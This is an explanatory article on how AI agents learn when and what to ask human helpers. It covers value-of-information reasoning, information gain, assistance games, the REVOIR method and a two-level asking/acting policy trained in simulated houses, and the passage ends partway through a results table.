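# How AI agents learn when to ask for help and what to ask

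## What it means for an agent to ask for help

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task as a series of actions, such as steering a robot through a building or editing the files of a software project. Often the agent lacks information the task depends on. Asking for help means sending a message to a person who may have that information, then using the reply to continue the task. Researchers train agents to do this because instructions are rarely complete, and because an agent that works well where it was trained can fail somewhere new.

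Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, give the example of a household robot whose owner sends it to find a newly bought rice cooker. The robot has no record of any such object and cannot find its way everywhere in the house, though it can navigate to familiar landmarks. The help it needs depends on what it does not know. If it is lost beside a couch it does not recognize, it needs to hear that it is in the living room, and learning where the cooker is would help little. If it does not know exactly what the owner wants or where the object is kept, it needs to hear that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. If it knows both its own location and the cooker's but cannot work out the route, an easier first destination helps most, such as the statue in the hallway.

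The helper is the person who answers, whom various papers call the assistant, the user, the teacher or the expert. A request is any message the agent sends to get information from the helper, whether a fixed signal or a free-form question.

### States, policies and rewards

The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the cooker is, and which doors are shut. The agent seldom has access to all of it, and instead receives an observation, such as a camera image, that describes the state partially and sometimes wrongly. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. A reward is a number that scores the result of an action, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. In the main experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, each move and each request has a cost of 0.01, and stopping has a cost equal to the length of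 the shortest path from the robot to its target.

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) combines these parts. Nguyen and colleagues write it as (S, A, T, c, D, ρ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and c gives the cost of each action. D is the set of possible descriptions, and ρ gives the probability of each description in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single observation may not identify the state, since two rooms can look alike, so the agent keeps a belief state, a running summary of everything it has observed and done. The agent tries to minimize the expected sum of costs, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H, over at most H steps.

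Asking fits easily into this scheme because a helper's reply is one more description of the state. A reply such as "You are in the living room" gives the agent information it could also get from a better camera, but replying takes up the helper's time.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, shifting toward the actions that earn more reward in the long run. Many methods use a Q-function, which *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) defines as an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward an agent will earn if it starts by taking action a in state s. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, and training fits the policy to reproduce what the person did. Woodward, Finn and Hausman, in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, argue that a reward is a single number that carries little information, while a demonstration takes a lot of effort.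 People also tend to decide on the rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when they are least sure what the agent will need to be told. When an agent can ask for help, people can give it information after it has become clear what the agent is missing.

Trial and error takes far more answers than people are willing to give. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues had about 180,000 training examples from a simulator but could collect only about 10,000 human dialogues for each of two tasks. Researchers therefore use simulated helpers, which are programs or language models that play the person who answers. A helper's design limits what an agent can learn from it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) deletes information from a task and has the simulated user reply to a question with the deleted text, so even a vague question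 can bring back the missing detail. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user is a language model that is told the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The simulated user may correct a misreading in one sentence but must not give away the answer.

Both of those helpers have the correct information, which real people may not. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers on behalf of varied simulated users, who are less dependable. Of these users' answers, 78% added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case an agent reasonably asked which year was meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed.

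### Asking, guessing, searching, declining and handing over

An agent guesses when it fills the gap with an assumption and carries on. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that is building a daily sales report but doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. If the agent picks one, the report will run, but late-evening sales may land on the wrong date without anyone noticing. Guessing spares the helper an interruption, and it may well be the best choice when a mistake is easy to spot and undo.

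Searching means looking for the answer in material that the agent can already reach. An agent that buys parts for a procurement manager may find a missing specification in the records of earlier orders. Wang and colleagues model how the chance of success falls after each failed search. Suppose the chance that the records contain the specification is one half, and that a single search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then succeeds with probability 0.25. The probability for the next search falls to 0.17 after one failure and 0.10 after two, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the specification. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a simpler rule, a prompt that tells the model to ask only about the user's intent and never about data it could retrieve with its tools. That rule leaves out the effort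 of searching, which Wang and colleagues also count.

A model declines when it says it cannot answer and stops there. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes declining from asking by what the model could do with the user's reply. Suppose a town has two bridges and a user asks when "the bridge" opened. If the model can reliably give both opening dates, and they differ, it should ask which bridge the user means. If it can give neither, it should decline, because the user's reply would not help. If it can give only one, the paper's instruction is to answer with that one, which is debatable because the user may have meant the other bridge.

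An agent that hands over a task passes all of it to a person, while an agent that asks for help keeps the task and needs a reply it can interpret and use. OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, runs customer-service agents under escalation rules, and Wang and colleagues note that the thresholds can move when staff are short. Once a diner's complaint crosses the threshold, an employee takes over and settles it, so the agent doesn't need a reply.

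### Timing and content

Timing is the agent's decision at each step whether to ask for help or carry on. Content is what the agent asks for. An agent can get either one right and the other wrong.

Suppose the robot takes a rice cooker from a kitchen shelf, carries it upstairs, and then asks its owner whether she meant the old one or the new one. This is the right question, but asking it at the shelf would have saved the trip. Now suppose instead that the robot stops in a hallway it does not recognize, before it has gone the wrong way, and asks, "Could you give more context?" It has asked at a good time, but the question doesn't mention the hallway, so the owner describes the cooker's color and size when the robot needed the hallway's name.

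Current agents often ask about the wrong things. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had no bearing on any requirement. Better timing would have done little to improve the questions in these last two groups, which make up about three quarters of the total.

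The two decisions also depend on each other. Whether the robot should stop now depends on how much the best available question would improve the result, weighed against the drawbacks of asking it, and the best question changes as the robot moves. A robot trained only to detect its own uncertainty could stop in the right places but have nothing useful to ask. Such an agent has an acting policy, which does the task, and an asking policy, which chooses between acting, stopping and each kind of request. Nguyen and colleagues train the asking policy by reinforcement learning on top of an acting policy that already works.

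### History to 2017

Learners that ask for help go back at least to Clouse's 1996 University of Massachusetts dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes Clouse's rule for when to ask. The learner, or student, compares its Q-values for the available actions and asks for help if the gap between the highest and lowest is below a threshold, because the values then give it little basis for choosing. The teacher replies with the action it would take, and the student takes that action and learns from the result as usual.

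Another line of work began in interface design, where *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated asking as a problem of expected utility. Its test system, LookOut, used each email a user opened to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility. Suppose, for example, that acting when the user wants it and staying quiet when the user does not each have a utility of 1, the two mistakes have a utility of 0, and asking has a utility of 0.8 in either case. The expected utility is then p for acting, 1 − p for staying quiet and 0.8 for asking, so the system should ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the user is busy and the utility of asking is only 0.6, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, and if that utility falls to 0.5, the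 range vanishes. Horvitz also studied when to interrupt, and found that people wanted more time with a long email than with a short one before they accepted help with it.

Torrey and Taylor also studied students and teachers, but let the teacher decide when to give advice. In the game Pac-Man, the teacher could recommend up to 1,000 moves, about half the length of one well-played game. The advice helped most when the teacher saved it for states where the choice of action mattered and the student was about to choose wrongly, but such a teacher has to watch all the time. Amir and colleagues used Pac-Man to compare letting the teacher decide with letting the student ask. After 200 training games, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. They also tried two opposite rules for students who ask. One student asked when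 the gap between Q-values was small, meaning it was unsure, and the other asked when the gap was large, meaning the choice mattered. The results did not differ significantly. A beginner's estimates are a poor guide to when the beginner needs help. All this advice came during training, and Torrey and Taylor removed the teacher when they measured performance, whereas the rice-cooker robot asks while doing its job.

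Li and colleagues added question-asking to dialogue systems trained by reinforcement learning. Their learner answered a teacher's questions about films and could first ask one question of its own. It received 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of between 0 and 2 for asking, so a question was worth asking if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than half the penalty. Learners with complete information stopped asking at a lower penalty than learners with gaps. In separate supervised experiments, when the film the teacher had in mind was missing from the learner's database, accuracy was below 1% without a question and 88.5% with one. Learners could also become dependent on asking. When the teacher's questions were misspelled, learners that had always asked during training scored 64% once they could no longer ask, compared with 75% for learners that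 had never asked.

In most of this early work, the request was generic. Clouse's student could only request advice, and the reply was a recommended action. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Li and colleagues, the task fixed the type of question in advance, so the agent only had to learn when to ask. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020) kept this simplification, giving the agent one extra action that queries the teacher in any state at a fixed cost. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2015), in *Asking useful questions*, similarly objected that much research on human and machine learners had studied only one type of question, the request for an item's label. One exception was *Question Asking to Inform Procedure Learning*, in which Myers cataloged questions for software that learns routine online tasks from demonstrations and presented methods for choosing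 when to ask and which question to ask.

Recommending an action also requires the helper to know what actions the agent can take and which is best at that moment. The owner of the rice cooker can say that it is in the kitchen, but she may not know how far the robot should turn its wheels.

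## What a question is worth to a decision

A helper's reply is useful to an agent if it leads the agent to a better action than it would otherwise have taken. Suppose the rice cooker is in the kitchen with probability 0.7 and in the pantry with probability 0.3. The robot has time for one trip, and the reward is 10 if it brings back the cooker and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot acts now, it should try the kitchen, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it first asks where the cooker is, and the owner always knows, it goes to the right room and earns 10. Asking therefore raises its expected reward by 3. If asking also lowers the reward by 1, the robot still gets 9, which is more than 7, so it should ask.

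### The value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out this calculation for agents that run on language models. Let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know, here the cooker's location, and let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possibility. U(θ, a) is the reward for taking action a when θ is the truth. The value of acting now is the expected reward of the best action:

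V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), with the sum over all θ.

To evaluate a question q, the agent goes through the possible answers. An answer y would change its probabilities from b to b′, and it would then choose the best action again. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

value of q = Σ p(y) V(b′) − V(b), with the sum over all answers y,

where p(y) is the probability of each answer. The agent subtracts each question's cost from its value, asks the question with the largest remainder, and acts if no remainder is above zero. Put another way, it asks if its expected reward after the best question, minus the cost, is higher than its expected reward for acting now. In the robot's case the comparison is 9 against 7.

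The rule explains why a fixed confidence threshold works badly. If the robot gives the kitchen a probability p of at least one half, the location question is worth 10 × (1 − p), so the robot should ask until p reaches 0.9. If the cooker were worth 100, it should ask until p reaches 0.99. Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online from vague instructions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the rule with several alternatives, including agents that asked until their confidence passed a threshold tuned by hand for each task and each penalty for asking. The value calculation needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

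Dong and colleagues take the principle from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), in which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the same problem for someone who can collect a sample of data before making a decision. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1966 paper in which Howard imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal any unknown quantity exactly. What the clairvoyant's answer is worth is the expected value of perfect information:

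Σ b(θ) maxₐ U(θ, a) − V(b).

No actual question about θ can be worth more than this. For the cooker's location the limit is 3, and asking the owner is worth the full 3 because she is always right. The limit is easy to calculate because it doesn't depend on what the helper might say. If every question costs more than the limit, the agent can act without considering any of them. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Rao and Daumé later used this quantity to rank clarification questions.

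Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost exactly would add 1/96. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit, although the rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost. The rival bid is worth more because a company that knows it can decide whether to win the contract. A company that knows only its own cost can avoid bidding below that cost, but it still has to guess what bid will win.

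### Information gain

Many systems choose questions by a different standard, the expected fall in uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived such a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a belief is H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits, and the information gain of a question is

H(b) − Σ p(y) H(b′).

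Suppose the robot doesn't know the cooker's color either. There is only one cooker in the house, and it is equally likely to be red, white, black or silver. Asking about the color yields log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while asking about the location yields only 0.88 bits, because the kitchen is already the more likely place. An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the color. But whatever the owner answers, the robot will still go to the kitchen and find the cooker there 70% of the time, so the color question is worth nothing, and asking it leaves the robot with 6.

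Lindley offered the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, which he contrasted with experiments meant to reach decisions. Howard complained about people who applied Shannon's theory to decisions anyway. He pointed out that under that theory, if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, hearing of either event conveys the same amount of information.

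Information gain is still practical, because an agent can compute it without knowing the task's rewards or what it would do after each answer. It also picks sensible questions in a guessing game, where every bit of information helps identify the target. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows that it is a special case of the value of a question. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, and asking carries no penalty, the improvement in expected reward from asking equals the information gain. Information gain therefore suits an agent whose whole task is to know something. Several training methods reward it directly, and they have the same limitation.

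People who judge questions by reading them can make the color mistake too, since "What color is it?" looks reasonable. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids such judgments by setting tasks that a solver can optimize exactly. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, asks a simulated helper about specific objects, and submits a plan. The solver can find the best plan with or without a given fact, so it can compute whether a question was worth asking.

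### Corrections and unreliable answers

The location question is worth 3 only if a wrong trip is final. Suppose instead that the robot can correct a wrong guess by walking on to the pantry, which lowers its reward by 2. Acting now then earns 10 if the cooker is in the kitchen and 8 if it is not, for an expected reward of 9.4. Asking still earns 9, so the robot should go without asking. The answer is as informative as before, but it now prevents only a 30% chance of losing 2, which is worth 0.6. Asking would be the better choice again if a wrong trip lowered the reward by more than about 3.3.

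Suppose that mistakes are final but the owner is right only 80% of the time. If she says "kitchen", the probability of the kitchen rises from 0.7 to about 0.90. If she says "pantry", the probability of the pantry rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, just enough to change where the robot goes. Following her answer succeeds 80% of the time and earns 8 on average, or 7 after the cost of asking, which is the same as the robot would earn without asking. At 70% reliability, hearing "pantry" would leave the two rooms equally likely. The reply would carry about 0.1 bits of information, but it would be worth nothing because it would give the robot no reason to change its plan.

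### Why timing depends on content

The rule compares acting with the best question available, so the agent has to work out what it would ask to decide whether to ask. If the robot could ask only about color, it should never ask, however unsure it is about the room. More realistically, suppose the robot can ask only a vague question, such as "Tell me about the rice cooker," and the owner mentions the location one time in four. The question is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of asking, so the robot should go straight to the kitchen. Asking is worthwhile only if she mentions the location more than one time in three.

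An agent that asks poor questions should therefore rarely ask. If its designers train it to ask whenever it is uncertain, it will over-ask, making requests whose answers don't justify the time and effort of asking. If they fit its timing to its poor questions and later improve the questions without retraining the timing, it will under-ask, because it has learned to stay quiet where it could now ask something useful.

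A question's value also depends on what the robot can do with the reply. If it cannot open the pantry door, it can succeed only when the cooker is in the kitchen. Its expected reward is 7 with or without the answer, so the answer is worth nothing. If it can open every door but drops the cooker one time in five, acting now is worth 5.6 and acting on the reply is worth 8, so the question's value falls from 3 to 2.4. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gives the general version. An agent that would act the same way whatever it believed gains nothing from any answer. If an agent picks the best action for its current beliefs, it can expect to do at least as well after an answer as before, provided that it interprets the answer correctly and its options stay the same.

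### Assistance games

So far the robot has been missing a fact about the house. It may also not know whether the owner wants the old cooker or the new one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game for this situation. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are their two actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Later work, including *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), calls this an assistance game.

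In such a game, the robot's payoff is the human's payoff, so learning about θ is valuable whenever the answer could change the robot's best action, by the same formula as before. Designers don't have to add curiosity separately. If they had instead given the robot the fixed goal "fetch the new cooker", it would have no doubt about θ and would assign no value to asking about the owner's wishes, even if the designers had guessed those wishes wrong.

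Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the game with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person and infers the reward the person is pursuing. That method assumes the person performs the task as well as possible and ignores the robot. But someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is a poor teacher. The person would teach better by explaining the steps and showing the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

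They also describe a game in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two paperclips. The robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. People who know that an agent is learning from them therefore have reason to choose their actions and words based on what it will infer.

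Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a partially observed Markov decision process in which each hidden state pairs a state of the world with a possible θ. They also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to store the whole history. These results assume that the two players can agree on their policies before the game begins, which a robot and a new owner have not had the chance to do.

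### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, which appeared in September 2026, applies this theory to language models with a method called REVOIR. It involves no training and instead prompts a model to make each estimate that the value formula needs. One test question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and several television versions.

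The model first lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that represent the agent's belief about what the user means. Suppose the 1947 film has a weight of 0.5 and the other versions share the rest. The model then drafts an answer, naming the 1947 actor, and grades it against each meaning. If the answer is worth 1 for the right film and 0 for any other, answering now has an expected value of 0.5.

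Next, the model writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each of the five meanings. After each simulated reply, it revises the weights, drafts a new answer and grades that answer. The weighted average of these grades, minus the costs, is the value of asking. (The paper uses "VoI" for this expected reward after the reply, while Dong and colleagues use it for the improvement, but the decision is the same.) If "Which version do you mean?" would always settle the matter, the value of asking it is 1 minus its cost, and REVOIR asks it when that value is more than 0.5.

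Users can often correct a wrong answer, so REVOIR adds the chance of a correction to the value of acting. It sets that chance to one minus the largest weight, which gives 0.5 here. If corrections carry no penalty and always lead to the right answer, acting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Asking a question with no penalty is also worth 1, and REVOIR acts when the two are tied.

The paper first tested the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a list of possible meanings for each. A simulated helper replied to the agent, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The paper also tested a version of REVOIR that worked the same way but sought information gain instead of a better answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and no corrections, REVOIR scored up to 0.553, asking 5.6 questions to reach that score. The information-gain version peaked at 0.540,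 and with a larger allowance it asked 9.1 questions without doing better.

These differences are small, but so was the room for improvement. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer and put it into its own words scored 0.619. A cruder method scored 0.564, slightly higher than REVOIR, but processed more than three times as much text. It drew 20 responses from the model, took a vote on whether to ask, and kept the best response from the winning side.

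When users could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, as the theory predicts. With the largest allowance for message length, the average total of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. With the smallest allowance, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but users also made 1.25 corrections, so the total rose slightly. The information-gain version asked almost as many questions as before.

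The second set of tests used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of the user's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. These are the results for users whose preferences the agents had not seen before:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
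| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, guesses whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, guesses each preference separately, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, guesses each preference separately, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Has the full list of preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The fine-tuned policy came from ReflectionDPO, a method that trains a model to ask questions whose answers bring its actions closer to those of a teacher that knows the user's preferences. REVOIR scored 13 points higher while asking about a fifth as many questions. On familiar users, REVOIR scored 58.8% and the fine-tuned policy 44.1%, but the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of the user it was serving, so the result for new users is a fairer comparison.

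The table also suggests that the rule for asking accounts for only part of REVOIR's performance, which also depends on how well the agent describes what it doesn't know. When REVOIR guessed at whole profiles and had no examples, it did no better than a standard prompting method, which satisfied 36.8% of preferences. Tracking each preference separately raised its score by more than 16 points with almost the same number of questions.

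The standard method was ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions and decides for itself when to ask. On the ambiguous questions, ReAct agents running on GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when reasoning effort was set above low, and their answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The paper attributes this to the models spending the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on deciding whether to ask. That is an inference from their behavior, but it fits the results, and it implies that more reasoning alone does not improve decisions about asking.

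Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem in another way, by answering the Santa question with the actors from five versions. With some reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, though the grading did not penalize length. For a factual question, such a list may serve the user well, and it leaves a clarifying question with almost no value. A robot that has to bring back one rice cooker can't cover several interpretations at once.

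### Where the estimates can fail

REVOIR's simulated replies come from a model of the user, so its calculation is only as accurate as that model. Suppose the owner of the cooker is right 60% of the time, but the robot believes she is always right. It expects 9 from asking. If it follows her answer, it succeeds 60% of the time and gets 5 on average, whereas going straight to the kitchen would have averaged 7. The guarantee that answers cannot hurt on average holds only if the agent correctly estimates how reliable they are. Contradictory answers in *PersonaCUABench* were associated with much lower scores, and real users may not be reliable either.

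*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested a milder failure, in which simulated users dismissed a fifth of the clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but when the agent's answer was final, it still gave the most accurate answers with both Llama models tested. A dismissal mostly wastes a question, while a wrong answer can mislead the agent. Nine people also read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may let more answers stand than the simulated user did. If so, an agent that relies on them to correct its mistakes will sometimes get no correction.

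*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action in an assistance game depends on the human's whole policy. The answer "the kitchen" is strong evidence if the owner checks before she answers, but no evidence if she says it every time. The game also assumes that the human and the robot have the same goal. Fickinger and colleagues study robots that serve several people with different wishes, where one person may gain by misleading the robot about what she wants.

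Setting the penalty for asking a question is also difficult. Dong and colleagues used a fixed penalty per question. On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR applied no penalty to messages within its word limit, so the agent could interrupt any number of times without penalty if the questions and replies were short. On ADAPT, the penalty was 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. None of these figures came from measuring how interruptions affect people. An error in the penalty often doesn't change the decision. For example, the robot that values the location at 3 should ask at a penalty of either 0.5 or 2.5. But when mistakes are easy to fix and the question is worth only 0.6, the same error can reverse the decision.

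REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, assuming that it will act as soon as it has the reply. This can mislead, as Howard's bidding company shows. Knowing both its own cost and the rival bid would add 29/96 to its profit, more than the 28/96 total of what each fact is worth alone. The gap can be much larger. Suppose the cooker is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs, and the robot can instead bring an old saucepan, which is worth 6 for certain. One question tells it the floor and another tells it which of the two rooms. After either question alone, its best guess at the room is worth 5, so it would still bring the saucepan. An agent that looks one question ahead therefore asks neither question, even though asking both would let it fetch the cooker for 10, or 8 after subtracting 2 for the questions.

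The ADAPT results may contain errors of this kind. Questions there carried almost no penalty, yet REVOIR stopped after about two and finished more than 9 points below the agent that had the full list of preferences. Further questions might have closed some of that gap, although the agent that always asked did worse with 22. Simulating further ahead soon takes a lot of computation, because every simulated reply leads to a new set of questions and replies. Reinforcement learning can also account for later questions, since the long-run reward it estimates for asking includes their effects.

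## A two-level policy that chooses between acting and asking

*Learning When and What to Ask* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) introduced a framework in which an asking policy sits above an acting policy. The paper calls these the intention policy and the execution policy. The final version appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. The framework trains the asking policy on whole episodes, so it can discover questions that help only in combination. The asking policy learns by trial and error because Nguyen and colleagues think copying people's questions would not teach an agent the limits of its own knowledge.

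### The five choices

The acting policy reads two descriptions, one of the place where the robot is and one of the place it should reach, and gives a probability to each possible move. It can't ask for anything. The asking policy has five choices:

- CUR asks the helper to describe the robot's current location.
- GOAL asks the helper for a fuller description of the current goal.
- SUB asks the helper for a subgoal, an easier destination on the way.
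- DO lets the acting policy make one move, the one it considers most probable.
- DONE declares that the robot has reached its current goal. If that is the main goal, the episode ends.

The three requests change only the descriptions that the acting policy takes as input, not the robot's position or the policy itself.

These five choices are the actions of a second POMDP built on top of the first. The first POMDP's actions are moves through the house. A state in the second consists of the robot's situation, the description the robot has of it, and a list of goals. The result of each choice depends on the helper, who replies to requests, and on the acting policy, which picks the move after DO. The acting policy is therefore part of the asking policy's environment. Nguyen and colleagues keep the acting policy fixed while the asking policy learns, so this environment doesn't change during training.

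The robot keeps its goals in a stack and always pursues the one it added last. Each entry pairs a place with the robot's description of it. SUB adds an entry, DONE removes the last entry, and GOAL rewrites the description in the last entry. CUR and DO don't change the stack. In the main experiments, the stack holds at most two entries, so the robot can have only one subgoal at a time. The number of steps it can take to reach that subgoal is limited to three times the shortest distance.

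Suppose the rice cooker is five moves away and the robot starts beside a couch it does not recognize. An episode could go like this:

| Step | Choice | What happens | Goal stack afterwards (current goal last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | The owner asks for the rice cooker | Cooker |
| 1 | GOAL | She says it is in the kitchen, next to a sink | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
| 2 | CUR | She says the robot is in the living room | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
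| 3 | DO | The robot moves to the living-room door | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
| 4 | SUB | She tells it to go to the statue in the hallway | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink); statue (hallway) |
| 5 | DO | The robot enters the hallway | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink); statue (hallway) |
| 6 | DO | The robot reaches the statue | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink); statue (hallway) |
| 7 | DONE | The robot drops the subgoal | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
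| 8 | DO | The robot enters the kitchen | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
| 9 | DO | The robot reaches the sink | Cooker (kitchen, by the sink) |
| 10 | DONE | The episode ends | Empty |

### Costs and inputs

Each move or request adds a penalty of 0.01, so the total for this episode is 0.08. Dropping a subgoal adds no penalty, and the robot gets none for stopping short because it ends the task at the cooker. If it had chosen DONE a second time at the statue, two moves short of the cooker, the total would have been 2.06.

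A robot that learned only from these totals would get little guidance about which of its ten choices had helped. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjust the cost of each step using Φ(s, g), the distance from the robot's location s to its current goal g:

adjusted cost = cost + Φ(next s, next g) − Φ(s, g).

A move that brings the robot one step closer now has a cost of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so the robot gets credit for it at once. At step 4, the current goal changes from the cooker, four moves away, to the statue, two moves away, so the request has an adjusted cost of −1.99. The robot loses this bonus at step 7, when it drops the subgoal. The cooker, now two moves away, becomes the current goal again, and the step has an adjusted cost of 2. Over the whole episode, the adjustments cancel out except for the starting distance of 5, which makes the adjusted total 0.08 − 5 = −4.92. No choice can affect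 the starting distance, so the adjustment doesn't change the best policy.

The asking policy has three inputs: the acting policy's internal features (the numbers that summarize what it has read and done so far), the probability the acting policy gives to each move, and the asking policy's own last choice. It doesn't read the descriptions directly. It can detect when the acting policy divides its probability evenly among three doorways, for example, and learn from experience how often such a split leads to failure and which kind of reply tends to resolve it, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold. When the acting policy is confidently wrong, the move probabilities don't reveal the error, although the internal features might.

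### Training in simulated houses

The experiments used the Matterport3D simulator, which represents each house as a graph whose nodes are locations. The robot moves between neighboring nodes. A typical task is to find a mug in a kitchen, which takes a path of 5 to 10 nodes. The helper has one exact location in mind, and the robot succeeds only if it stops there, even if the house has other mugs in other kitchens.

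Descriptions in these experiments are lists of features, whereas a real robot would have images and sentences. A rich description names the room and gives the name, distance and direction of up to 20 objects within five meters. A sparse description mentions only objects from the 100 most common kinds, out of about 1,000. It also omits the room's name when it describes the robot's current location.

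In the first phase, the acting policy learned from 82,104 examples to imitate a program that always takes the shortest path. It had rich descriptions, but training removed some features at random so it could work with fewer. In the second phase, the robot had only sparse descriptions, to mimic a robot that perceives the real world less well than it perceives its simulator. The asking policy then learned from 65,133 tasks, some in the original 36 houses and some in 18 others. A CUR or GOAL request returned a rich description. A SUB request returned a subgoal about halfway along the shortest path, at most three nodes away. If that subgoal was right next to the robot, the helper described the exact move to make.

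The asking policy learned by an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the total cost V from the current step to the end of the episode. Training compares V with C, the cost that actually followed, and changes the asking policy in proportion to

(V − C) ∇ log ψ(a),

where ψ(a) is the probability that the policy gave to its choice a, and ∇ log ψ(a) is the direction of change that makes this choice more likely. If the rest of the episode went better than the critic expected, V − C is positive and the choice becomes more likely. Because C covers everything up to the end, a request can earn credit for a good move many steps later. Nguyen and colleagues had to train the critic by itself before they could train the two networks together.

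### What the learned requests added

The final tests covered three situations: a familiar house with a new starting room, a familiar house with a new kind of object, and a house the robot had never been in. The request counts are averages over all three.

| Asking policy | New start | New object | New house | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% | 0 |
| GOAL once | 67.2% | 56.6% | 9.7% | 1.0 |
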